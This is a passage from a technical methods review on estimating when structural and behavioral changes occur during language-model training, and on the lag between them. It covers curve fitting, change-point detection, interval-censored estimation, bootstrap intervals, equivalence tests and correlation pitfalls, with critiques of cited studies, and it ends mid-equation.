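Suppose two markers are both at 0.02 at step 1,000 and 0.98 at step 2,000. With a threshold of 0.5, linear interpolation puts both onsets at step 1,500, even if one marker jumped at step 1,100 and the other at step 1,900. If noise raised one marker's first value to 0.10, its onset would move to step 1,455, and the researcher would report a 45-step lag caused only by noise.

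Interpolation works better when the changes are wide compared with the gap between checkpoints. In the table, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and there is no noise. The structural midpoint is at step 1,200 and the behavioral midpoint is at step 1,800, so the true lag is always +600 steps.

| Width of both curves | Interpolated structural onset | Interpolated behavioral onset | Recorded lag |
|---|---|---|---|
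| 50 | 1,491 | 1,509 | +18 |
| 150 | 1,370 | 1,630 | +259 |
| 400 | 1,243 | 1,757 | +513 |

The recorded lag is too small in every row, and it is smallest for the most sudden changes.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses a simpler convention, dating an ability to the midpoint between the first checkpoint where the network's top prediction is right and the checkpoint before it. Where Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, this date can be off by up to 500 steps either way.

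The paper then compares attention patterns at the same two checkpoints and reports that they change when the ability emerges. The way it chooses heads makes this result likely. The paper copies each head's later attention pattern into the earlier checkpoint and selects the 16 heads whose copied patterns most change the probability of the right answer. If a head had formed its pattern before the gap, copying that pattern would have little effect, and the head would probably not be selected. The copying itself is better evidence, because transferring these patterns recovers most of the ability, whatever the order of events inside the gap.

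### Fitting a logistic curve

Fitting uses all the checkpoints instead of just two. To fit a four-parameter logistic curve, a researcher first guesses the lower and upper levels from the two ends of the record, the midpoint from where the data cross half height, and the width from the slope there. An optimizer then adjusts all four to minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the data. The researcher uses the fitted midpoint c as the onset.

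Fitting a logistic curve can't date a change if no checkpoint falls on the rise. Suppose a marker stays at 0.02 up to step 1,000 and at 0.98 from step 2,000. A curve with midpoint 1,100 and width 10 passes within 0.0001 of every point, and so does one with midpoint 1,900. With the midpoint at 1,500, any width up to about 110 steps fits to within 0.01. The optimizer starts at the half-height crossing, step 1,500, and stays there because moving the midpoint would barely improve the fit. Two markers with this record therefore get the same date, even if they rose at different steps. The fitted curve still looks smooth and matches the data almost perfectly.

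One checkpoint on the rise determines only a combination of the curve's midpoint and width. If a marker that climbs from 0 to 1 is at 0.2 at step 1,500, the midpoint is 1.39 widths later, but the width is unknown. Determining both takes at least two checkpoints on the rise. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 widths, so checkpoints no more than 2.2 widths apart guarantee at least two in that range.

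*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) shows how often such fits can fail, though it fits the same curve across a network's layers instead of across training. A linear probe at each layer tests for some linguistic information, and the index measures how steeply the probe's accuracy rises (the inverse of the width). Rahbar caps the index at 300, where the rise takes less than the distance between two layers, and 116 of 504 fits (23%) reached that cap. Some of these curves did jump between neighboring layers, but many others came from inputs so corrupted that the probes were close to guessing, which left no rise to fit. Dropping the capped fits lowered the average index for standard transformers from 130 to 77. A width at its limit can therefore mean a very sudden change or no change at all, and the midpoint is unreliable in both cases.

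Logistic fits are more useful for long, dense records. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) fits logistic curves to a network's loss on individual tokens and finds localized drops at very different times, which add up to a smooth overall loss curve. It illustrates the fits with high-signal examples, five from each of ten stretches of training, so the examples show the fit working where the drop stands out from the noise. If a single logistic curve were fitted to the overall loss, its midpoint would depend on the mix of tokens, and its width would mostly reflect how far apart their drops are.

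### Joining straight lines

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fit a piecewise-linear curve to the prefix-matching score of the best head over training. The curve has three joined straight lines, for the early flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. They define the onset as the first knot, where the first two lines meet.

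The first knot of a piecewise-linear fit marks the start of a change. If the outer lines are flat and the checkpoints are dense, the best such fit to a logistic curve has its first knot about 2.6 widths before the midpoint, when the rise is only 7% complete. For two logistic curves with midpoints at step 1,000 and widths of 50 and 200 steps, the first knots fall at steps 870 and 480, a lag of −390 steps. Logistic fits to the same curves give a lag of zero because the midpoints coincide. If no checkpoint falls on the rise, the first knot, like the logistic midpoint, can lie almost anywhere in the gap between the surrounding checkpoints.

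In an earlier paper from the same group, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) did not fit a curve. They used the first checkpoint above a threshold, which they considered less sensitive to small fluctuations than the point of greatest acceleration. They found that specialized heads form at about the time a model best predicts human reading times. Many of their checkpoints are at doubling intervals, so two changes that appear to coincide in one model could differ in timing by up to a factor of two. Their stronger evidence is that the two times vary together across models over three orders of magnitude, in three of the four reading datasets.

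The piecewise-linear study saved 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens, 20 of them in the first tenth of training. It trained some configurations with three random seeds because a fit to a single run could be noisy. In one configuration, the three onsets came at about 94 million tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.7 million tokens (about 2%). That is much smaller than the 10 million tokens between neighboring checkpoints there. A fit can place a knot between checkpoints because the heights of the surrounding points carry some information about where it belongs. But all three runs use the same checkpoint spacing, which can make their knots fall closer together, so the true spread may be larger.

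Fitting every marker the same way didn't remove the effect of how behavior was scored. Aoyama and colleagues also measured behavior on repeated random sequences, both by the network's accuracy and by the average rank of the right token among its predictions. They fitted equations that predict each onset from the training settings. For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, the equations predict onsets at about 2,900 updates for prefix matching, 3,400 for average rank and 9,200 for accuracy. Accuracy comes last because a prediction counts as correct only when the right token ranks first.

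### Change-point detection

Change-point methods divide a series into segments where its statistical properties appear to shift. The simplest version assumes that each segment has a constant mean. It chooses the division that minimizes the sum of squared deviations from the segment means plus a fixed penalty for each change point. PELT, a widely used algorithm, speeds up this search by discarding positions that cannot belong to the best division.

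The penalty determines how large a shift must be to count. Splitting a segment into parts with n₁ and n₂ points, whose means differ by D, lowers the squared error by D² · n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂). The algorithm accepts the split only if this reduction exceeds the penalty. For a series of n points, a common penalty is 2 ln n times the noise variance, which is 5.9 times the variance for 19 points. The researcher also sets a minimum segment length, which prevents a single outlier from becoming its own segment.

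These methods suit markers that jump between two flat levels. If a marker instead rises steadily, the best single split is at the middle checkpoint, which on a doubling grid comes very early in training. Two markers that rise slowly and steadily throughout the record would therefore get the same date, even if they differed in other ways.

Rahbar applied PELT to the steepness index at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, with a minimum segment length of three checkpoints. The checkpoints were at step 0, at each doubling from 1 to 512 and from 1,000 to 64,000, and at step 143,000. PELT found one change, at step 256. The index averaged 39.57 before that step and 66.02 from it onward. Rahbar concludes that a distinct phase of training precedes the formation of induction heads, but did not measure when the heads formed in this run. The date used for them, about step 2,000, comes from the work of Olsson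 and colleagues.

The evidence for this change is weak. The index reached almost 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar considers a likely fitting artifact. Without that checkpoint, the later average falls to about 40, the same as the earlier one. The minimum segment length kept the spike from forming its own segment, so the algorithm averaged it with its neighbors. The spike also makes the series so noisy that a mean-shift model should not have produced the split. The split lowers the squared error by about 3,300, but the variance left within the segments is about 3,600, and the common penalty would be nearly six times that variance. Rahbar doesn't report the penalty or the cost function.

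The date could also come from the checkpoint grid. Step 256 is the middle one of the 19 checkpoints, where a slow drift would produce a split. A software default could have had a similar effect. Rahbar used the ruptures library, which considers only every fifth position by default, according to its *pelt reference*. ruptures' *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)* describes this setting as a way to save computation. On this series, the default would allow new segments to begin only at steps 16, 512 and 16,000, and step 256 is the last checkpoint before step 512. Rahbar doesn't give this setting either.

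A minimum segment length of three checkpoints also covers very different amounts of training at different points on the grid. The first possible segment covers steps 0 to 2, while the last covers steps 32,000 to 143,000, over three quarters of training. According to the documentation of skchange, another implementation of PELT, a minimum segment long enough to contain more than one change can lead to a worse division. On a doubling grid, three checkpoints span a factor of four in training time, so a segment of that length could easily contain two changes.

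Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a language model on 100 million words and tracked how strongly it preferred the acceptable sentence in each of the 67 categories of BLiMP. They then ran two change-point methods on the resulting curves. One, a version of CUSUM, chooses the checkpoint with the largest difference between the average before it and the average after it. The other came from the ruptures library. For one kind of determiner–noun agreement, CUSUM placed the change at step 20,000 and the ruptures method placed it at step 6,850. For the nine categories in which the correct preference emerged late, the average steps were 20,367 and 6,994 respectively.

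Both methods have a weakness. This version of CUSUM doesn't account for the number of checkpoints on each side, so it can place the change near either end of the record, where one of the averages covers only a few noisy points. On a steady ramp, the difference between the two averages is the same at every checkpoint, so the date depends only on noise. The ruptures dates all fall on just five checkpoints. This would happen if the method considered only every fifth position, but the paper doesn't state the setting.

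Manna and colleagues propose a critical phase of structure formation that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. They also say that the attention weights of different layers begin to diverge at about steps 4,000 to 6,000, coinciding with the change points. But only two categories have a CUSUM date between 5,000 and 7,000. Most of the other dates are much earlier or much later, and averaging them produces a date in between. The ruptures dates cluster near this period, but perhaps only because the method had few dates to choose from.

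### Steps, tokens and logarithms

If the batch size stays constant during a run, steps and tokens are proportional, and a fit places the onset at the same point in training in either unit. The unit matters when comparing runs with different batch sizes. According to the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, making the batch eight times as large divides the number of updates before induction heads form by about 2.2 but multiplies the number of tokens by about 3.7. Lags averaged over such runs therefore also depend on the unit.

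Switching the horizontal axis from steps to the logarithm of tokens can change the measured lag between two markers, even within one run. The step at which a finely sampled curve crosses a threshold stays the same, but the steepest point, the interpolated crossing and the best-fitting line can all move. Suppose two markers follow logistic curves in the logarithm of training time, both with midpoints at step 1,000. Training time triples while the faster marker rises from 10% to 90%, and grows ninefold while the slower one does. Both curves are steepest at step 1,000 when plotted against the logarithm. When they are plotted against steps, the faster one is steepest at step 880 and the slower one at step 577, a lag of 303 steps.

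*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides training into stages at the flat points of a curve that estimates the complexity of the network's solution. It finds these points by smoothing the curve with a Gaussian process and taking the slope against the logarithm of time. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint intervals, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and how close to zero a slope must be to count as flat. In its small language model, prefix matching and in-context learning both change during the fourth stage, from about step 8,500 to step 17,000. The two changes are therefore at most about 8,500 steps apart, though a different amount of smoothing could move the stage's boundaries.

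The better scale for a fit is usually the one on which the rise looks symmetric and the checkpoints are roughly evenly spaced. For language models early in training, this is often a logarithmic scale. Fitting on both linear and logarithmic scales shows how much the choice matters.

### Checking the processing

Plotting the raw values with a dot for every checkpoint shows whether any point lies on the rise. If none does, no fitted curve, however smooth, can date the change more precisely than the interval between the checkpoints on either side of it. Both markers should then get the same smoothing window, time scale, type of fit and parameter limits.

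Refitting with one checkpoint left out at a time shows whether a single value determines the date. Rahbar's change point would probably have failed this test at step 1,000. If removing a checkpoint on the rise shifts the date a lot, that suggests the grid is too sparse for the method, even if the original fit was excellent.

The most informative check is to run the whole procedure on simulated curves. A researcher can generate pairs of curves with known lags, such as −500, 0 and +500 steps, sample them at the real checkpoint steps, add noise of the observed size and process them exactly like the data. Repeating this with the curves shifted to different positions between checkpoints shows which lags the procedure can recover. If it returns nearly the same answer for all three lags, a lag of zero in the real data is very weak evidence that the changes coincide. The simulated curves should include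 some lopsided ones and some with different widths, because a logistic fit will look better than it is if every test curve is logistic.

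## Estimating the lag and its uncertainty in one run

The lag measured in one training run could easily have been different with other test questions, checkpoints at slightly different steps or another onset rule. A reported lag therefore needs an interval and a statement of which of these sources of variation the interval covers. The lag also varies between runs that differ only in their random seed, but that variation can't be estimated from one run.

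### Where the uncertainty comes from

A score from a finite test has sampling error, and dividing that error by the slope of the curve gives the error in the estimated date of the change. If a network answers half of 320 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 2.8 percentage points. An accuracy curve with a width of 200 steps rises one point every 8 steps at its midpoint, so this error shifts the estimated halfway date by about 22 steps. With a width of 2,000 steps, the shift is about 220 steps.

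Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints because each checkpoint records the weights at an arbitrary moment, and adding more questions wouldn't remove this fluctuation. Yang and colleagues studied whether networks copy a nearby example or apply the rules in the prompt, and measured how much the answer depends on the value that the question requests. After the first trillion tokens of OLMo-2-7B's training, this effect ranged between 2.9 and 5.3 nats across neighboring checkpoints on the same prompts. For the finished model, resampling the prompts changed their related measure D by only about 0.4 nats in either direction.

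The gaps between checkpoints also add uncertainty, as does the choice of rule or fitted curve. For SmolLM3-3B, Yang and colleagues give two estimates of when accuracy rose above chance. The first checkpoint above chance came at 4.1 trillion tokens, but a fitted logistic curve crosses chance at 7.6 trillion. In the older OLMo-7B-0424, the choice of rule changes which shift came first. D first turned negative at 838 billion tokens but hovered around zero until 2.3 trillion, and the fitted accuracy curve crossed chance at 1.6 trillion. The lag is about +0.8 trillion tokens if measured from D's first crossing and about −0.7 trillion if measured from its lasting one.

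Some alarm rules give a longer lead but raise more false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* tests an alarm, computed from a network's outputs, that is meant to go off before grokking. The median lead was 1,068 steps under the chosen rule and 1,774 under a looser one. But the chosen rule raised an alarm in 6 of 12 runs that never grokked, and the looser one in 11 of 12. An alarm that goes off early in nearly every run will nearly always precede grokking when grokking occurs, so a lead time means little without the false-alarm rate.

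### Estimating onsets from brackets

Medical statisticians often have to date events that happened at some point between two clinic visits. Let T be the onset and S(t) the probability that T comes after time t. An onset in the bracket from L to R contributes this likelihood:

P(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R)

An onset after the last checkpoint contributes S(L), and an onset before the first contributes 1 − S(R). Multiplying these terms over many onsets gives a likelihood for the curve S.

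A single run can supply many onsets if a researcher dates each attention head or test question separately. When every bracket is a single gap in the same grid, the best estimate of S is the share of onsets in each gap. Turnbull's estimator, which assumes no particular shape for S, also handles overlapping brackets. Suppose two heads cross their threshold between steps 0 and 1,000, and a third crosses between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A fourth head has no usable score at step 1,000, so its onset could be anywhere between steps 0 and 2,000, and its bracket overlaps the other three.

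The algorithm starts with half of the probability in each gap and splits the fourth head the same way. That gives the early gap 2.5 of the 4 heads, or 0.625. It then splits the fourth head again in proportion to the new estimate and repeats this until the estimates stop changing, at two thirds for the early gap and one third for the late one. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* applies the same estimator to survivors, whose date of virus clearance is known only to fall between two tests.

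Turnbull's estimator requires non-informative censoring, a condition that *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes* also stresses. A checkpoint schedule fixed before training meets this condition, but checkpoints chosen after seeing when the change happened may not. The estimator also does not determine how probability is distributed within a gap. With only one behavioral onset and one structural onset, it returns just their brackets.

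A lag depends on two censored events. Epidemiologists have the same problem with the incubation period, the time from infection to the first symptoms, because they usually know each event only to the day or to a range of days. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, advise always adjusting for this double interval censoring. The likelihood of one pair of brackets adds up every combination of dates they allow:

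∫∫ g(s) · f(b − s) db ds

Here s ranges over the structural bracket and b over the behavioral bracket. The function g is the density of the structural onset within its bracket, and f is the density of the lag. *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* uses this formula with a uniform g and tries lognormal, Weibull and gamma densities for f.

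None of those three shapes allows a negative delay. That makes sense for an incubation period, but for a neural network it would assume that the structural change comes first, which is usually what we are trying to find out. A normal distribution allows negative delays. So does the method in *Nonparametric serial interval estimation with uniform mixtures*, which also assumes no particular shape. It was built to estimate the time between the start of one person's symptoms and the start of symptoms in the person they infect, which can be negative.

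A researcher who has dated many abilities and their associated structures in one run can estimate f from those dates. Charniga and colleagues warn against replacing each bracket with its midpoint, because this can bias the result. Here, using midpoints would also turn every tie into a lag of exactly zero. However, in some of the simulations in *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data*, the midpoint method had almost the same mean squared error as Turnbull's method, though more bias.

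Leaving out abilities that never appear can do more harm. These abilities tend to have long lags, so the average lag of the rest is too short. Epidemiologists call the equivalent error right truncation. It arises during an ongoing outbreak, when people with long incubation periods don't have symptoms yet. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the mean incubation period of early COVID-19 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. In a training run, the researcher knows which abilities are missing and can include them in the likelihood as onsets after the last checkpoint.

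### A lag from one pair of brackets

One pair of onsets can't determine the shape of f. A Bayesian estimate instead starts from a prior distribution over where each onset lies in its bracket. *Understanding the infection severity and epidemiological characteristics of mpox in the UK* treats unknown dates as uniform draws from their intervals, within a larger model. For a single run, a researcher can draw many pairs of onsets from the prior, subtract one onset from the other in each pair, and use the differences to get an interval for the lag.

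If both onsets fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with independent uniform priors, the lag has a triangular distribution that peaks at zero. The chance that it is longer than x steps in either direction is (1 − x/1,000)². Setting this to 10% gives x = 684, so the central 90% interval runs from −684 to +684 steps. The chance that the lag is shorter than 100 steps in either direction is only 19%.

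Now suppose that the structural onset falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and the behavioral onset between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The lag must be positive, and it averages 1,500 steps. For it to be under 500, the structure must form late in its bracket and the behavior early in its own. The pairs of onsets that satisfy this form a triangle with an area of 500²/2 in a rectangle of 1,000 by 2,000, so their probability is 6.25%, and the lag exceeds 500 steps with a probability of about 94%.

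A uniform prior assigns equal probability to every step, while a log-uniform prior assigns equal probability to every doubling of training time and so puts more probability near the start of each bracket. The table compares the two.

| Brackets and prior | Mean lag | Central 90% interval | Chance that the lag exceeds 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in 1,000–2,000, uniform | 0 | −684 to +684 | 12.5% |
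| Both in 1,000–2,000, log-uniform | 0 | −684 to +684 | about 12.5% |
| 1,000–2,000 and 2,000–4,000, uniform | 1,500 | 447 to 2,553 | 94% |
| 1,000–2,000 and 2,000–4,000, log-uniform | 1,443 | 436 to 2,541 | 93% |

The prior hardly matters here because the bracket spans only one doubling, but it matters more when the bracket is wider. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that after 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 already had a head attending to the previous token but could not yet copy repeated sequences. It could do so by the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. A uniform prior puts the median date of the ability at 11 billion tokens, and a log-uniform prior puts it at 4.6 billion. The paper rightly calls this an ordinal lead, because the order is known but the length of the lead depends mostly on the prior. Even the order depends on counting a head with a previous-token score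 of 0.22 as formed.

The choice of prior matters more when a bracket is open at one end. Marin-8B's accuracy on the task of Yang and colleagues was already above chance at the first public checkpoint, after 2.7 trillion tokens. With a uniform prior starting at zero, the median estimate of when it rose above chance is 1.35 trillion tokens. A log-uniform prior can't start at zero, and if it starts at 2.7 billion tokens, the median is about 85 billion.

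These calculations also assume that the two onsets are independent, but researchers often measure both because they expect one to cause the other. Suppose a researcher expects a short lag and gives it a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200 steps. Finding both onsets in the same 1,000-step gap only reduces the standard deviation to about 180 steps. The interval for the lag is narrow almost entirely because of the prior, so a paper that reports such an interval should also show the result under a flat prior.

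### Resampling the test questions

The bootstrap estimates how much an onset depends on which questions are in the test. The researcher draws a new test of the same size from the original questions, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. Recomputing the whole curve from the new test gives a new onset. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the onsets form an interval.

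The bootstrap for a lag should be paired. In each repetition, the researcher uses the same resampled questions for both markers at every checkpoint and records the difference between the two onsets. An unusually easy set of questions can make both onsets early, and this shared error mostly cancels in the difference. If each onset has a standard deviation of 100 steps and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 63 steps, compared with 141 if they are treated as independent.

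Comparing two separate intervals can therefore hide a clear lag. With onsets at steps 1,000 and 1,200 and the numbers above, the separate 95% intervals are 804 to 1,196 and 1,004 to 1,396. These overlap, but the paired interval for the lag is 76 to 324 steps, which excludes zero. If the structural marker is measured on different inputs, such as random tokens, pairing is impossible, so the researcher resamples each set of inputs separately.

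Any step that uses the questions to choose what to measure also has to be repeated in each bootstrap resample. Yang and colleagues picked the five heads that pushed hardest toward the right answer and the five that pushed hardest toward the copied one, then asked when the first group overtook the second in OLMo-2-7B. When they selected heads on one set of prompts and measured them on another, the crossing came at 630 billion tokens. When they swapped the two sets, it came at 1.68 trillion. A bootstrap that kept the selected heads fixed would have missed most of that uncertainty.

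Some resampled curves never reach the threshold. Dropping them makes the interval too narrow and too early, because they have the latest onsets. The researcher should count each one as having an onset after the last checkpoint, so its lag is longer than the time from the structural onset to that checkpoint. If more than 2.5% of resamples never reach the threshold, the 95% interval has no upper limit within the record.

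Yang and colleagues compute their intervals only from the resamples that crossed, though they also report how many never did. In OLMo-2-13B, the fitted date for the ability to write out the right form without being given options is 8.4 trillion tokens, beyond the 5 trillion on record, and 8% of resamples never crossed. The 97.5th percentile of the other 92% is therefore only about the 90th percentile of all resamples. For three of the six abilities in Pythia-1.4B, between 77% and 100% of resamples never crossed, and the paper gives no dates for those abilities.

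A bootstrap can't compensate for a very small sample. The median lead of 1,068 steps before grokking, based on the four grokking runs in which the alarm went off, has a 95% bootstrap interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. With four values, the 95% percentile interval for a median always runs from the smallest value to the largest.

### What the pretraining dates of Yang and colleagues support

During the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, D changed sign between 336 and 630 billion tokens. D is positive when the closest example controls the answer and negative when the requested value does. Accuracy crossed chance at 1,464 billion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,270 to 1,675 billion from 300 resamples of the test items. When Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with 320 new prompts, D again changed sign between 336 and 630 billion tokens in 99.9% of resamples, and accuracy crossed chance after D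 changed sign in every resample.

This is good evidence for the order in this run, but the length of the lag is less certain. Subtracting the ends of the bracket from the original accuracy date gives a lag of 834 to 1,128 billion tokens, and including the uncertainty in that date widens the range to 640–1,339 billion.

On the new prompts, accuracy crossed chance at 1.79 trillion tokens, outside the original interval. If both dates are about equally precise, they differ by 2.2 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would happen by chance about once in 40 times. This suggests the interval may be too narrow, but the new date is still far from the bracket in which D changed sign.

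The order of the two events also depends on the version of the task. When short codes replaced the invented word endings, the same model's accuracy rose above chance at 143 billion tokens, with an interval of 115 to 178 billion. The requested value first had the larger effect at the 168-billion checkpoint, which is inside that interval. Yang and colleagues say that the two events coincide at this resolution, so their order is unresolved.

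An item bootstrap can give a misleadingly narrow interval when checkpoints are sparse. For example, Pythia-1.4B began to copy the requested word stem on more than 85% of prompts at an estimated step 2,037, with a 95% interval of 2,012 to 2,118. This interval is 106 steps wide, but Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so the whole interval falls between the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000.

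The score at step 2,000 was presumably just below 85%, so a smooth curve through the points would cross 85% soon afterwards. The score may well have risen that way, but if it had stayed level until step 2,900 and then risen, the checkpoint values and the interval would have been the same. Resampling the prompts slightly changes the scores at the checkpoints but not the steps at which they were measured, and every resample is fitted with the same kind of curve across the gap.

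Suppose a score jumps from 10% to 90% at step 1,900 and the researcher has checkpoints only at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Linear interpolation puts the halfway crossing at step 1,500. With 320 questions and independent errors at the two checkpoints, the bootstrap gives a 95% interval of about 1,471 to 1,529. The jump came about 370 steps after the end of that interval, and using more questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong step.

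A researcher can combine both sources of uncertainty by finding the bracket in each resample and then drawing a date from inside it. Here, every resample would give the bracket from 1,000 to 2,000, and the 90% interval would run from 1,050 to 1,950. To cover fluctuations between evaluations as well, the researcher can add simulated noise to the measured value at each checkpoint before finding the bracket, using the scatter on flat stretches of the curve to set the size of the noise. The choice of rule is not random, so reporting a separate interval for each reasonable rule is clearer than averaging over them.

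### Testing for coincidence

If a lag interval runs from −700 to +700 steps, either change could have come first, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they were simultaneous. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes the same mistake in the life sciences, where researchers routinely treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". An equivalence test can show that the lag is smaller than a given amount, though no test can show that it is exactly zero.

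*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. The researcher first states a margin, the smallest lag that would matter, say 200 steps. One test checks whether the data rule out a lag of −200 steps or less, and the other checks whether they rule out +200 or more. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the changes coincide to within 200 steps. In practice, the researcher checks that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. In the table, the estimated lag is always +60 steps, but its standard error varies.

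| Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −234 to +354 | −187 to +307 | Unresolved |
| 60 | −58 to +178 | −39 to +159 | Coincide to within 200 steps |
| 30 | +1 to +119 | +11 to +109 | Structure first, by less than 200 steps |

In the last row, the structural change comes first, but the two changes still coincide to within the margin. Which finding matters depends on the purpose. A lead of 60 steps may be useless as a warning but still count against a theory in which the behavior changes first.

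Researchers have to choose the margin before they look at the lag. Otherwise they could set it to the checkpoint spacing and count any tie as a coincidence. They can usually base the margin on the study's purpose. For example, if the structural marker is meant to give a warning, the margin could be the shortest lead that leaves time to act.

The lag's interval also has to include uncertainty about when each onset occurred between checkpoints. If both onsets fall in the same 1,000-step gap, interpolating them and resampling the questions might give a lag of +10 steps with a 90% interval of −25 to +45. This would pass an equivalence test with a 200-step margin, even though the real lag could be almost 1,000 steps. With independent uniform priors on the two onset times within the gap, the 90% interval is ±0.684 times the checkpoint spacing, so two onsets in the same gap pass this test only if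 the checkpoints are no more than 292 steps apart.

### Comparing whole curves

Some researchers avoid defining an onset and compare the two curves over the whole record. The simplest way is to correlate the markers' values across checkpoints, but the correlation will almost always be high if both markers rise during training. Any two curves that rise at every checkpoint have a rank correlation of exactly 1, even if one rises mostly before step 1,000 and the other mostly after step 100,000.

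Curves can be strongly correlated even without a common trend. Udny Yule showed in 1926 that this can happen with independent series, and he called the results nonsense correlations. The standard example is a pair of random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random change. Xie and Zhu (2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that Spearman's rank correlation between two such walks keeps a standard deviation of about 0.47 however long the walks are. By comparison, with 2,000 observations, any correlation beyond ±0.044 is significant in the usual test at the 5% level.

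As the number of checkpoints grows, this threshold shrinks but the spread of the correlations doesn't, so the chance of a false positive approaches 100%. Xie and Zhu show that shuffling one of the series fails for the same reason, as does a bootstrap that resamples pairs of observations. This bootstrap resamples checkpoints, unlike the paired bootstrap described earlier, which resamples test questions. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) reports that distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships, doesn't solve the problem.

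Two common remedies are to remove the trend from each curve and to correlate the changes between neighboring checkpoints. Suppose two unrelated markers each jump once from 0 to 1 in a long record with evenly spaced checkpoints. The first jumps 30% of the way through, and the table shows the results for different timings of the second jump.

| Second jump | Correlation of values | After removing a linear trend | Correlation of adjacent changes |
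|---|---|---|---|
| In the same gap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% of the way through | 0.80 | 0.40 | about 0 |
| 50% of the way through | 0.65 | −0.11 | about 0 |
| 70% of the way through | 0.43 | −0.54 | about 0 |

The values correlate strongly even when the jumps are far apart. Removing a straight line helps in the third row but produces a sizable negative correlation in the last, because a straight line fits a jump poorly. Changes between adjacent checkpoints correlate only if both jumps fall in the same gap, so for sudden changes this method only detects ties. The correlation of 1 in the first row is therefore no more informative than an apparent coincidence.

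Real markers also fluctuate throughout training, and correlating their changes can show whether the fluctuations match. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between independent stationary series, which have no lasting drift, follows a normal distribution around zero in long records. This is a sound statistical reason to correlate changes rather than values, because the changes of a random walk are stationary and its values are not.

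In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) report several of these correlations side by side. They fine-tuned each of three pretrained language models five times on each of six tasks, for 90 runs in all. Their behavioral marker was the gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy. The other marker measured how differently individual training examples spread their influence over a fixed set of weights.

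| Comparison within each run | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0.841 | 90 |
| After removing a linear trend | 0.772 | 89 |
| After removing a quadratic trend | 0.468 | 82 |
| After removing a logarithmic trend | 0.435 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 |

The association remains in every version of the analysis, but removing a quadratic or logarithmic trend eliminates about half of the original correlation. Removing only a linear trend would have made the association look much more robust. Li and colleagues also compute each correlation within a run and count runs, rather than checkpoints, as replicates, so they don't treat neighboring checkpoints as independent evidence. None of the correlations shows which marker changed first, because they all compare the markers at the same moments or over the same intervals.

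Correlating changes doesn't always remove a shared trend. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied 144 components of Pythia-1B while the model completed nested brackets. For each component, they measured how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in its weights and how much the predictions change when its output is removed. They used all 154 public checkpoints, reserving six for choosing settings.

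Ji and colleagues found a median rank correlation of 0.59 between the values of a component's sensitivity and its removal effect, but only 0.15 after they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. With the same controls, the correlation between changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51. It was still 0.26 when they paired each component's sensitivity with the removal effect of a different component chosen at random, and 0.50 when they used the median removal effect of all components. Most of the association therefore reflects changes that affect the whole model, though 82% of components had a higher correlation with their own effect than mismatched pairs would predict.

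Any study of two curves could use this control. If a behavior correlates about as well with unrelated structures as with the proposed one, the correlation is weak evidence that the behavior is linked to the proposed structure. Ji and colleagues also used a block bootstrap, which resamples blocks of 16 neighboring checkpoints to preserve the dependence between them. This works with 148 checkpoints, but with 20, a single block would cover most of them.

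The uneven spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also affects these results. Of the 153 gaps between its public checkpoints, 142 come after step 1,000, and a rank correlation weights every gap equally. Over the full set, a correlation of changes between adjacent checkpoints therefore mostly describes later training, whereas induction heads form near the start.

### Lagged correlations and Granger tests

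A researcher can estimate a lag from whole curves by shifting one curve by some number of checkpoints and finding the shift that gives the highest correlation. The peak is usually flat, so a little noise can move it. For two jumps near the middle of a record with 20 checkpoints, a shift that is off by one checkpoint still gives a correlation of about 0.9. On a doubling grid, the method estimates a constant ratio between the curves' dates instead of a constant lag.

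A Granger test checks whether the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. If past values of a structural marker help predict accuracy, but past accuracy doesn't help predict the marker, then the structure "Granger-causes" the behavior. The standard test needs evenly spaced observations without a lasting trend, which rules out most raw marker curves. Its result also depends on how the sampling interval compares with the real delay.

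Suppose the structural marker y and the behavioral marker x fluctuate around stable levels, and y affects x one step later:

y(t + 1) = 0.5 y(t) + noise

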